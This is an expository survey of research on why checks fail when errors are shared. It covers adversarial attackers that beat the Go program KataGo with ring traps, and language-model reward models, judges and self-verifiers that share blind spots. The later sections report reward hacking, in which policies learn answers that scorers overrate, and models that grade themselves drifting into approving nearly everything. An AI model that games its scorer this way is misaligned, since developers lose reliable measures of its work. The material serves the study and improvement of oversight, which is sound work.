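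Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network, the attacker, from random weights to play against KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and it learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, it used its own network to choose its moves and sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy, so it looked for moves that KataGo would answer badly rather than moves that are good against everyone.

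Whenever the attacker won often enough, it got a stronger opponent. It first played successive versions of KataGo, then the last of them with more simulations, up to 131,072 per move. The training took about a million games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

An earlier attacker beat KataGo in a different way. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and this attacker got KataGo to pass in positions where it would lose if the game ended at once. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After KataGo's last move, its value output put its own chance of winning above 99.5%. But with eight simulations per move KataGo lost only 15% of games, and with 32 or more the attack stopped working. The policy and the value were both wrong, but search probably corrected them because a simulation that follows both passes reaches the end of the game, where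 the rules determine the score.

Wang and colleagues then modified KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and repeated the training. The new attacker learned to build rings:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the modified KataGo. With 4,096 simulations, the original lost slightly more often, in 97.3% of games. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by more than ten percentage points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it runs more than about 128 simulations, and that ten million take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker itself loses to amateurs and ranked as a novice on a public server.

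With 4,096 simulations, KataGo lost nearly as often as it did without search, so search rarely corrected the errors that made it lose. The lift within these games cannot be above 1, because the policy failed in all of them. The dependence appears only when these games are combined with ordinary ones, in which KataGo with search would almost never lose to a novice.

KataGo's own estimates gave no warning either. In a typical defeat, its predicted chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and then fell sharply, often one move before the attacker captured the ring. With 4,096 simulations, its predictions in lost games remained much less accurate than usual until about 40 to 50 moves from the end. An observer who trusted the planner because the network and the search were both confident would have noticed the problem too late.

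### More search on the same positions

To find out how much search KataGo would have needed, an expert player on the team picked ten games that it had lost with 1,600 simulations per move. In each one he found the last position from which it could still have won. The team then searched these positions again with larger budgets:

| Simulations | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
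|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

The first row has a zero because of how the expert chose the positions. More simulations did not always improve KataGo's choice. In one position, it ranked a winning move first after 50,000 simulations, an inconclusive move first after 100,000, and a winning move first again after 250,000.

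These games came from an earlier attacker, which had trained against KataGo running at most 256 simulations per move. Positions from the final attacker's games were harder for KataGo. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move and let it run a billion simulations on each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

The final attacker's traps were also deeper. In 25 of the earlier attacker's wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 of the final attacker's wins against ten million simulations, the average was 8.4 moves. The network probably overrates most of the positions the search reaches while the ring is on the board, and averaging does not remove errors they share. The search gets better information only from lines that reach the capture or come close to it. If each extra move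 made the search ten times longer, two more moves would make it a hundred times longer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes KataGo harder to exploit but will not make it fully robust. They also give three reasons why the falling win rates might exaggerate the benefit of search:

- The attacker assumes that KataGo plays without search, so it predicts KataGo's replies less accurately as KataGo searches more.
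- KataGo with a very large budget differs from the opponents the attacker trained against.
- KataGo may build fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better.

The first reason clearly affected an older attacker, which won less often as KataGo searched more, but won all its test games once its own search also simulated KataGo's search. Replaying fixed positions avoids much of this problem, because the attacker has no more moves to make. Results from these replays support the conclusion that search helps, at least against traps that are not too deep.

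Wang and colleagues ran the largest searches on many parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time, using 1,024 threads for ten million simulations. Using more threads tends to weaken play for a given number of simulations, so a search of the same size on fewer threads might have lost less often.

### What the network gets wrong

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network follows the stones around the ring without detecting when it has returned to the start, so it would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. This cannot be a simple counting error, though, because a separate routine supplies the network with liberty counts.

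Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that the ring shape matters. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Inside the network, the difference was most visible in a few channels of layer 26, and training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels.

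Because the policy and value outputs share these layers, the policy probably gives little weight to moves that defend a misjudged ring, and the values used in the search also rate the ring as safe. Wang and colleagues did not test the priors and evaluations separately, so it is unclear how often the search explored the saving move too little and how often it explored the move but undervalued it.

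### Other Go programs have the same weakness

If the mistake came only from KataGo's particular weights, a separately trained program could catch it. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, which ran up to 40,000 simulations per move, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, which ran 80,000. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the attacker was still using KataGo's policy to predict their moves.

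Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert, did better than the attacker after studying its games and learning to build rings without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other people have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

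The exact traps therefore transfer poorly, but the weakness is widespread. Programs can also share a misjudgment despite low win rates, because a program may avoid the kind of position it would misjudge. Measuring how well Leela Zero could check KataGo would require giving Leela Zero the positions that KataGo misjudged and counting how often it made the same mistake.

### Three attempts to remove the weakness

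In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program.

KataGo's developers had already begun training it on ring positions to defend against the attack. In December 2022, Wu chose positions from the attacker's games and added contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's training games then started from these positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won about 6% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games with it. But after more training of its own, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations and 17.5% of 40 games against it with 100,000.

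Later versions of KataGo could also be beaten. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against the December 2023 version. One built rings, and the other got KataGo to give away two stones in a way that brought a dead group back to life. The second won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations but did much worse against larger searches. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training, and by May neither was a serious threat. A new attacker, which built larger rings, still won 75% of games against the May version running 4,096 simulations.

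Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games with 256 simulations. Yet the last attacker won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo with 4,096 simulations. All nine attackers used rings that a human would find about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one kind of ring did not reliably work against the next.

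Two further attackers, trained only against the final version, won 81% and 91% of games when it used 512 simulations, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. Search defended well against some ring attacks. The training also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go, by an estimated 107 Elo points.

KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer and so might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch on its own games. With 65,536 simulations, the new program played at about the level of a top human professional. The original ring attacker won 2.5% of games against the program when it used 512 simulations. After further training,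 the attacker won 78% of games against the program with 65,536 simulations.

For each defended program, the table shows how often the strongest ring attacker trained against it won with the two larger budgets:

| Defended program | 4,096 simulations | 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | – | 78% |

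Each row has a different attacker, so the table does not rank the defences. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger and stronger type of network that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so these figures may not apply to later versions.

The transformer's mistake was easy to reproduce on a small board. In one 11×11 position that Black can win, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% with 512 simulations. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Using 2,048 simulations also corrected the error in the original position, lowering the estimate to 6.5%. A search this modest was not enough for the deepest traps on the full board.

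The transformer shared neither weights nor training games with KataGo. It used the same input features, but other vulnerable programs such as Leela Zero were built separately, so those features are probably not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, which all these programs use, or deep learning more generally. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

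New weights and a new architecture made the existing attacks much less effective, but they did not remove the blind spot, because an attacker could still win regularly after training again. A separately trained network might therefore catch some of KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones, but it is not an independent check on them.

The trick with the two stones is further evidence that win rates understate the errors that networks share. The attacker that used it never beat the 2022 version of KataGo, even when that version used only four simulations. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions this attacker produced.

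### Stones that should not matter

KataGo can also go wrong when nobody has built a trap. In 2022, Lan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. They added one or two stones that should not affect the best move or either side's chances, and looked for positions where KataGo then switched from a good move to a losing one. The table gives the share of games that contained at least one such position:

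| KataGo's simulations | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

With one added stone, searches of five or ten simulations failed in more games than the network alone, and only larger searches helped. In one example, KataGo missed a move that captured a large group, and 50 simulations did not correct the mistake because the move's prior had become too small. In that case the prior had misguided the search, whereas with the rings the evaluations were clearly wrong too.

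Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 simulations to check that the extra stones did not matter, but recognized that its network might make the same mistake as the player being tested. They therefore also made KataGo evaluate the position after the move that had been best before they added the stones. This corrects for a low prior on that move, but it fails if the network also misjudges the resulting position.

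Amateur players needed only brief thought to confirm that 90% of the sampled additions were meaningless. Once they saw the right move, they could recognize all of the resulting mistakes the network made when it played alone, but only 70% of those it made when it used search, because those were subtler.

Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves, so the added stones make it look as if KataGo itself had just played a pointless move. Lan and colleagues found that this history explained many of the failures. When they averaged the policy's output over two versions of the position with different last moves, the share of games in which the network failed with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%.

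### Equally strong players can differ in how easy they are to exploit

Another comparison between playing with and without search comes from Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which a planner has to guess what the opponent holds. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, built a program that samples possible hidden cards and chooses the plan with the best average value. One version won 50.5% of games against ByteRL, the game's champion program, which does not search.

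Rubin then trained an exploiter against each program. It won 90.1% of games against ByteRL, but only 61.9% against a planner that sampled 16 sets of hidden cards. So two programs of about equal strength can differ greatly in how many weaknesses an opponent can find. The exploiter won 69.3% against a planner that sampled 64 sets, so more sampling did not help further.

The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from search. Rubin used a different network from ByteRL's, and the planners knew the opponent's deck in the exploitation tests but not in the matches that measured their strength. A cleaner test would be to train an exploiter against Rubin's network without search.

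### Whether these positions matter in ordinary use

Positions built by an attacker don't show how often search fails as a check in normal games. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although many professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

A rare blind spot is hard to detect from average results. Suppose one ordinary game in 100,000 contains a ring that KataGo misjudges, and KataGo loses 96% of those games. Those losses would be too rare to affect its rating. But an opponent who knows the weakness can try to create a ring in every game, as Pelrine did.

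Go programs also have blind spots in ordinary games that search does not reliably correct. In a ladder, one of the first tactics beginners learn, one player extends a group diagonally across the board while the opponent threatens to capture it at every move. Wang and colleagues report that Go programs can misjudge ladders even with thousands of simulations per move. KataGo avoids the problem because a separate routine reads the ladders and passes the result to the network.

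Despite using 65,536 simulations per move, the transformer misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence, and lost one of its games against professionals. Its opponent, Ryan Li, was playing a known opening, not one designed to attack the program. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers corrected by adding positions from the sequence to the training games. The transformer had trained without those positions.

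## Best-of-N selection when the reward model and the policy share a base model

In best-of-N selection, the system can choose only among the policy's samples, and it picks the one the reward model scores highest. Unlike in a game, there is no final result to correct these scores, so they are all a trained model's estimates unless the task comes with a proof checker or something similar.

Developers rarely train a reward model from scratch. They start with a base model, a language model that has already learned from a very large amount of text, and train it further on pairs of answers that people have compared. For a question x with answers y₁ and y₂, the usual method adjusts the scores r so that

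σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

matches how often people prefer y₂, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. This training typically uses tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so most of what the reward model knows about the world comes from the base model. If the policy started from the same base model, both may have the same gaps.

### Testing a scorer on other models' errors

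A reward model can do well in tests and still be a poor check on a particular policy, because the tests may contain few of that policy's typical errors. Suppose a developer uses a reward model to accept every answer above a certain score. Half of the policy's answers are right, and the reward model accepts 90% of those. In a test on other models' wrong answers, it accepted 5%. If the same rate held for this policy, then of 1,000 answers the reward model would accept 450 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so about 95% of the accepted answers would be right.

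But suppose the reward model shares two fifths of this policy's errors, and the filter accepts 90% of those. Then 180 of the 200 shared errors pass, along with 15 of the other 300. Only 450 of the 645 accepted answers, or 70%, are right. The developer's test would have shown 5% in both cases.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the formula behind these figures to measure what a check is worth. If a is the share of the policy's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

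a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f).

Subtracting a gives the "verifier gain", which is about 45 percentage points in the first case and 20 in the second. Lu and colleagues use it to predict the improvement when a system keeps drawing answers until one passes. The prediction is exact only if all questions are equally hard. If the policy always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong, a wrong answer to every hard question eventually passes, and the system is right 50% of the time, just as it would be without a check. Still, in tests of 144 pairs of models with up to ten draws per question, pairs with a higher predicted gain tended to improve more.

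### How a large batch brings out a rare error

A filter treats all accepted answers alike, but best-of-N returns the one with the highest score. This makes a rare error much more dangerous if the reward model likes it. Suppose the policy makes a particular error in 2% of its answers to a question, and the reward model scores that error above any right answer. Best-of-N then returns the error whenever the batch contains it:

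| Answers drawn | Chance that the batch contains the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |

Without the reward model, the system would make this error once in 50 answers, and the error would almost never win a majority vote among 100 answers. The reward model scores each answer only once, so drawing more answers cannot correct a wrong score, whereas more visits in a tree search can.

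### Reward models from the same pretraining run

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows how reward models with a common origin come to overrate the same answers. The researchers trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers then made five reward models from each copy, using the same human comparisons every time. On new comparisons of the same kind, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate.

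Next, they used one reward model to pick the best of several summaries of an online post and scored the chosen summary with the others. The table gives the average scores for the middle size, with 770 million parameters:

| Summaries to choose from | Reward model that chose | Others from the same pretraining run | Others from different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.33 | 1.23 |
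| 8 | 2.17 | 2.07 | 1.83 |
| 64 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |

With 64 summaries, the improvement was 92% of what the choosing model's own score suggested when measured by reward models from the same run, and 74% when measured by models from different runs. A developer who checked the selection with a second reward model from the same run would have mistaken part of the shared overrating for better quality. The 74% may also be too high, since all the reward models were trained on the same comparisons.

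Two reward models from the same run also chose the same summary out of 64 in 54.6% of cases, against 26.0% for models from different runs. The models were very small by current standards, but the difference appeared at all three sizes tested. The policy that wrote the summaries was a separate T5 model, so the experiment measured errors that reward models share with each other. It did not test whether a reward model shares errors with a policy from the same run, though that seems likely.

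### Values inherited from the base model

The base model also influences which answers a reward model prefers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They compared how the models ranked possible answers to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

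To test whether preference training removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. About 100,000 comparisons seemed enough to close most of it, but reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that point. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly from each other, perhaps because their training method preserved more of the base model.

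The preference for "love" over "freedom" appears in both the language models and the reward models built on them. A Gemma-based policy would therefore tend to write answers that a Gemma-based reward model already favours, and the reward model would seldom correct that tendency. Christian and colleagues did not test this by pairing policies with reward models. The preference is also not an error, and one-word answers are far from ordinary use.

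### Checking within and across model families

Many recent measurements use a simpler check, in which an ordinary language model decides whether a given answer to a question is right. A policy can then check its own answers with the same weights that produced them.

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks, from sudoku to specialist science questions. In their main comparison, 21 of the models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families. Checking across families brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. The models that answered questions best were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

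A second check with the same weights may find few errors because strong models already check their work while writing it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models' answers, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a model has already corrected the errors it can detect, the remaining errors are mostly ones it cannot detect. In Lu and colleagues' tests, training in reasoning made the Qwen models better at checking other families' answers but more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

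The gains were also larger for sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions of fact. A completed sudoku is the closest equivalent among these tasks to a finished game in a tree search, because anyone who knows the rules can check it without being able to solve the puzzle. Checking a fact usually requires the same knowledge as stating it.

Shared weights may not fully explain why self-checking works poorly. A strong model's errors are concentrated on hard questions, where any check is more likely to fail, while many of the errors it checks from weaker models are on easy ones. Lu and colleagues report that pairs of models that wrote more similar solutions accepted more of each other's wrong answers, but the same questions may also be hard for similar models.

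### Whether models accept their own errors more often

Separating these explanations requires several models to judge the same wrong answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six fairly small models that process images and text. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets and then checked their own answers, accepting 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Jin and colleagues then collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge every one, without telling them which model had written it. Their analysis accounted for how lenient each judge was, how easily judges in general accepted each model's errors, and how difficult each question was.

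All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. For example, if a model accepted 60% of comparable errors by other models, it would accept 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher.

The models might simply prefer answers in their own style, whether right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues used a smaller set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when those answers were wrong, but the difference was 26 points for Gemma 4 and close to zero or negative for three of the six models. A general preference for their own answers could therefore explain much of the effect in some models, though the preference lets errors through whatever its cause.

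Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the second contained the same error or a compatible one. Only about 8% of the new answers were right. We would expect this if the model lacks the knowledge to answer the question or misreads the image the same way each time.

Jin and colleagues got a better check from the same weights by giving the model a narrower task. When the model's second answer differs from its first, their method identifies an image feature that would distinguish them. The model then looks for that feature without seeing either answer, and a separate step decides which answer the observation supports. The method accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, its verdicts were correct only 61.2%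 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A poor check can also make answers worse when the policy uses its judgments as feedback. When models revised their answers over five rounds of ordinary self-checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With the narrower check, it stayed at about 41%.

### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

A developer can instead use a checking model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how much this is likely to help, using the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

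These figures show the share of joint errors that a comparison of the answers would miss. They are not lifts, because they do not measure how often two models are wrong together. Part of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

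When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because errors they shared with the grading model counted as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in judgments of free-text answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

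Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by how much more their answers agreed than their accuracy alone would explain. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, including models from other families, and the link remained after controlling for accuracy. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so as models improve, a checker from another company may become more accurate but less independent.

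A comparison with newer models also found many shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. They had expected the different designs to make different errors. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second such model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

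More expensive models from the same three companies repeated these errors too. When Jev passed its uncertain cases to a language model, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight. But errors here are disagreements with human raters, and on graded scales the models agreed more with one another than with the raters. Some of these errors may come from unwritten conventions among the raters or mistakes in their labels.

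### What averaging several judges cannot remove

Developers can also average the scores of several reward models or judges. Suppose the errors of J judges each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the formula for the variance of the average error:

v = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

This is the formula for averaging leaves in a tree search, with judges in place of leaves, so adding judges cannot reduce v below ρσ². A panel of J judges is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In a small test with real models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

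However, the test used another trained model in place of ground truth. Random errors in that model's scores make the panel's errors look more correlated than they are, and any errors the model shares with the panel make the panel look better than it is.

Selection makes the remaining error worse, because an answer can win by being overrated. Afrin and Shihab show that the average score of the chosen answer exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v × ln N), apart from any error that affects all answers to the question equally. For 100 answers, this gives the following limits, in multiples of σ:

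| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

These limits assume that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, but a blind spot can violate that assumption. If every judge overrates answers containing the error that appears in 2% of answers, all by the same large amount, and scores the rest exactly, the answer chosen from 100 is overrated by an average of about six standard deviations, twice the limit in the first row. Averaging the judges' scores does not reduce this, because they all make the same mistake.

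Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that averaging reward models helps, but helps less when the models come from the same pretraining run. They used their largest reward models to choose among 64 summaries, then compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one using a still larger reward model. The chosen summary was better in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from one pretraining run and 90.0% with five from different runs.

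Training policies against the average of five reward models from different runs did not prevent two changes in their outputs, because all five reward models favoured those changes. About half of an assistant's answers turned into lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. The reward models stayed fixed in these experiments, whereas developers sometimes update them during the policy's training.

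Disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 4 and every judge has overrated it by 4. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the scores alone can separate the two cases without further assumptions. Detecting a shared error requires outside information about quality, such as ground truth for a sample of the answers.

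Afrin and Shihab had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems with known solutions. The model was right only about 3% of the time, but at least one of its answers was right for about 37% of the test problems. Selecting by the average of five judges' scores gave a right answer for only 10% of the problems, and selecting by the best single judge gave one for 7.5%. No other way of combining the five judges did significantly better than the plain average.

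## Reward models trained at the same time as the policy

Best-of-N selection leaves both models unchanged. Developers also train policies using a scorer, which may be a reward model or an ordinary language model that judges answers. The policy writes answers, the scorer grades them, and an update makes highly graded answers more likely. Some developers train the scorer in the same run as the policy, which gives mistakes new ways to pass between the two.

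### Three arrangements

- **Frozen scorer.** The scorer is a separate model with fixed weights. It may have inherited the same biases as the policy from a common base model. Its scores also act as the policy's labels, so training pushes the policy towards answers that the scorer overrates.
- **Co-trained scorer.** The scorer is a separate model that learns from the policy's latest answers. The two now share data, and what the scorer learns depends on where the labels for those answers come from.
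- **Self-scoring model.** One set of weights both writes and grades the answers, so every update to one skill also changes the other.

The scorer can also be a frozen copy of the policy's starting weights. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) defines two scorers for image generators, one that uses the starting weights plus all training updates and one that uses the starting weights alone. Comparing them separates the effect of shared starting weights from the effect of shared updates.

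### How a model becomes lenient with itself

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a Cohere language model, to follow instructions while grading its own answers. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B judged its answer on each item and earned a higher reward the more items the answer passed. The researchers measured real progress with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that simple rules can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. The model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 training steps.

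Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" because the model ends up approving nearly every item. One of the two causes they give is correlated priors, meaning that the scorer starts with the policy's mistaken beliefs. It may be most overconfident about the answers the policy is most likely to write, which are the ones it has to score.

The second cause, gradient coupling, comes from the shared update. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and r(y) the score it gives that answer. The average score is Σ π(y) r(y), and a small update changes it by approximately

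Σ Δπ(y) r(y) + Σ π(y) Δr(y).

The first sum comes from changes in what the model writes, and the second from changes in how it scores the answers it already writes. The second sum is zero if the scorer is frozen. Suppose 60% of the answers are right, and the model accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives an average score of 0.62. Raising the share of right answers to 70% would increase the score to 0.69. If the model instead accepted 40% of the wrong answers, the score would rise to 0.70 with the answers unchanged.

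To prevent the collapse, the researchers trained the model to maximize

J = J_gen + λ_v J_ver − λ_p J_part,

where

- J_gen is the reward for the answers, based on the model's own grading;
- J_ver rewards correct verdicts on examples with known labels, and optionally on the model's own recent answers, which it labels by voting several times on each item;
- J_part is the rate of "yes" votes on suspicious items, meaning those that got at least one "yes" although the answer failed the checklist as a whole;
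- λ_v and λ_p set how much the last two terms count.

The known labels mainly address the mistaken beliefs, and the penalty addresses the drift towards leniency. The table compares several versions with frozen scorers and with the rules themselves:

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
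| The model itself, known labels, λ_p = 0.5, 3 votes | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with λ_p = 0.1 | 100 | 75.6% |
| Known labels and recent answers, 3 votes | 100 | 76.3% |
| Known labels and recent answers, 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model | 200 | 82.4% |
| Exact rules | 200 | 87.2% |

These runs only partly measure the separate effects, because Dash and colleagues report no run that leaves out just the known labels or just the penalty. The runs with safeguards also lasted only 100 steps, so the safeguards may have delayed the collapse instead of preventing it.

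Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer helps separate the two causes. The copy could not become more lenient, and the policy neither worsened nor improved, apparently because a scorer that shared its judgments gave it no useful feedback. GPT-OSS-20B worked much better as the scorer, but it was both more capable and less closely related to the policy, so the comparison does not show how much its independence mattered.

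### When the majority answer serves as the label

Some methods train without known correct answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards every answer that matches it. This works well even on some questions where the label is wrong, because wrong answers that differ from the label still correctly get no reward.

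Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, describe how this protection disappears. Suppose that out of 64 answers, 20 agree on the same wrong result, 10 are right and 34 are wrong in other ways. Only those 34, or 53%, get the correct reward from the majority label. Training then makes that wrong result more common. Once 60 answers agree on it, with two right and two wrong in other ways, only 3% of the rewards are correct. The researchers call this the "consensus trap". In their run with a small Qwen model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70%.

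Discarding questions on which the answers disagreed helped at first, but the benefit faded as training made the answers more alike. Pan and colleagues instead had the same model check the majority answer as a verifier. It examined up to eight solutions that reached that answer, and they kept the question for training only if it approved more than half of them. To train the verifier, they labeled solutions with the majority answer "correct" and an equal number with the rarest answer "wrong".

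This repaired much of the damage. The share of correct labels among the questions kept rose from 75% to 88%, and over 90% of rewards stayed correct. The verifier caught about 22% of wrong labels at the start and nearly 50% at the end, while rejecting only about 5% of correct ones. If these rates apply to all the majority answers, the formula for accepted answers in the previous section implies that about 71% of the majority answers were correct at the start and 79% at the end. Roughly half of the improvement in the labels would then have come from better answers and half from a better verifier.

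Balancing the "correct" and "wrong" examples may be essential. When the researchers combined majority labels with an earlier training method that didn't balance the examples, the verifier learned to reject almost everything. The model then revised even its right answers, and its accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. That method also used a different training algorithm, so the lack of balance may not have been the only cause.

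### Why freezing the scorer is not a safe default

A frozen scorer cannot become more lenient, but the policy can still learn to write answers that the scorer misjudges. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on mathematics with a scorer that was also given the known answer to each problem. With the scorer frozen, a Llama model's average result on five benchmarks fell from 38.5% to 24.8%. In a similar run with a Qwen model, the reward rose nearly to its maximum just as test accuracy collapsed, a sign that the policy had found wrong answers the scorer accepted.

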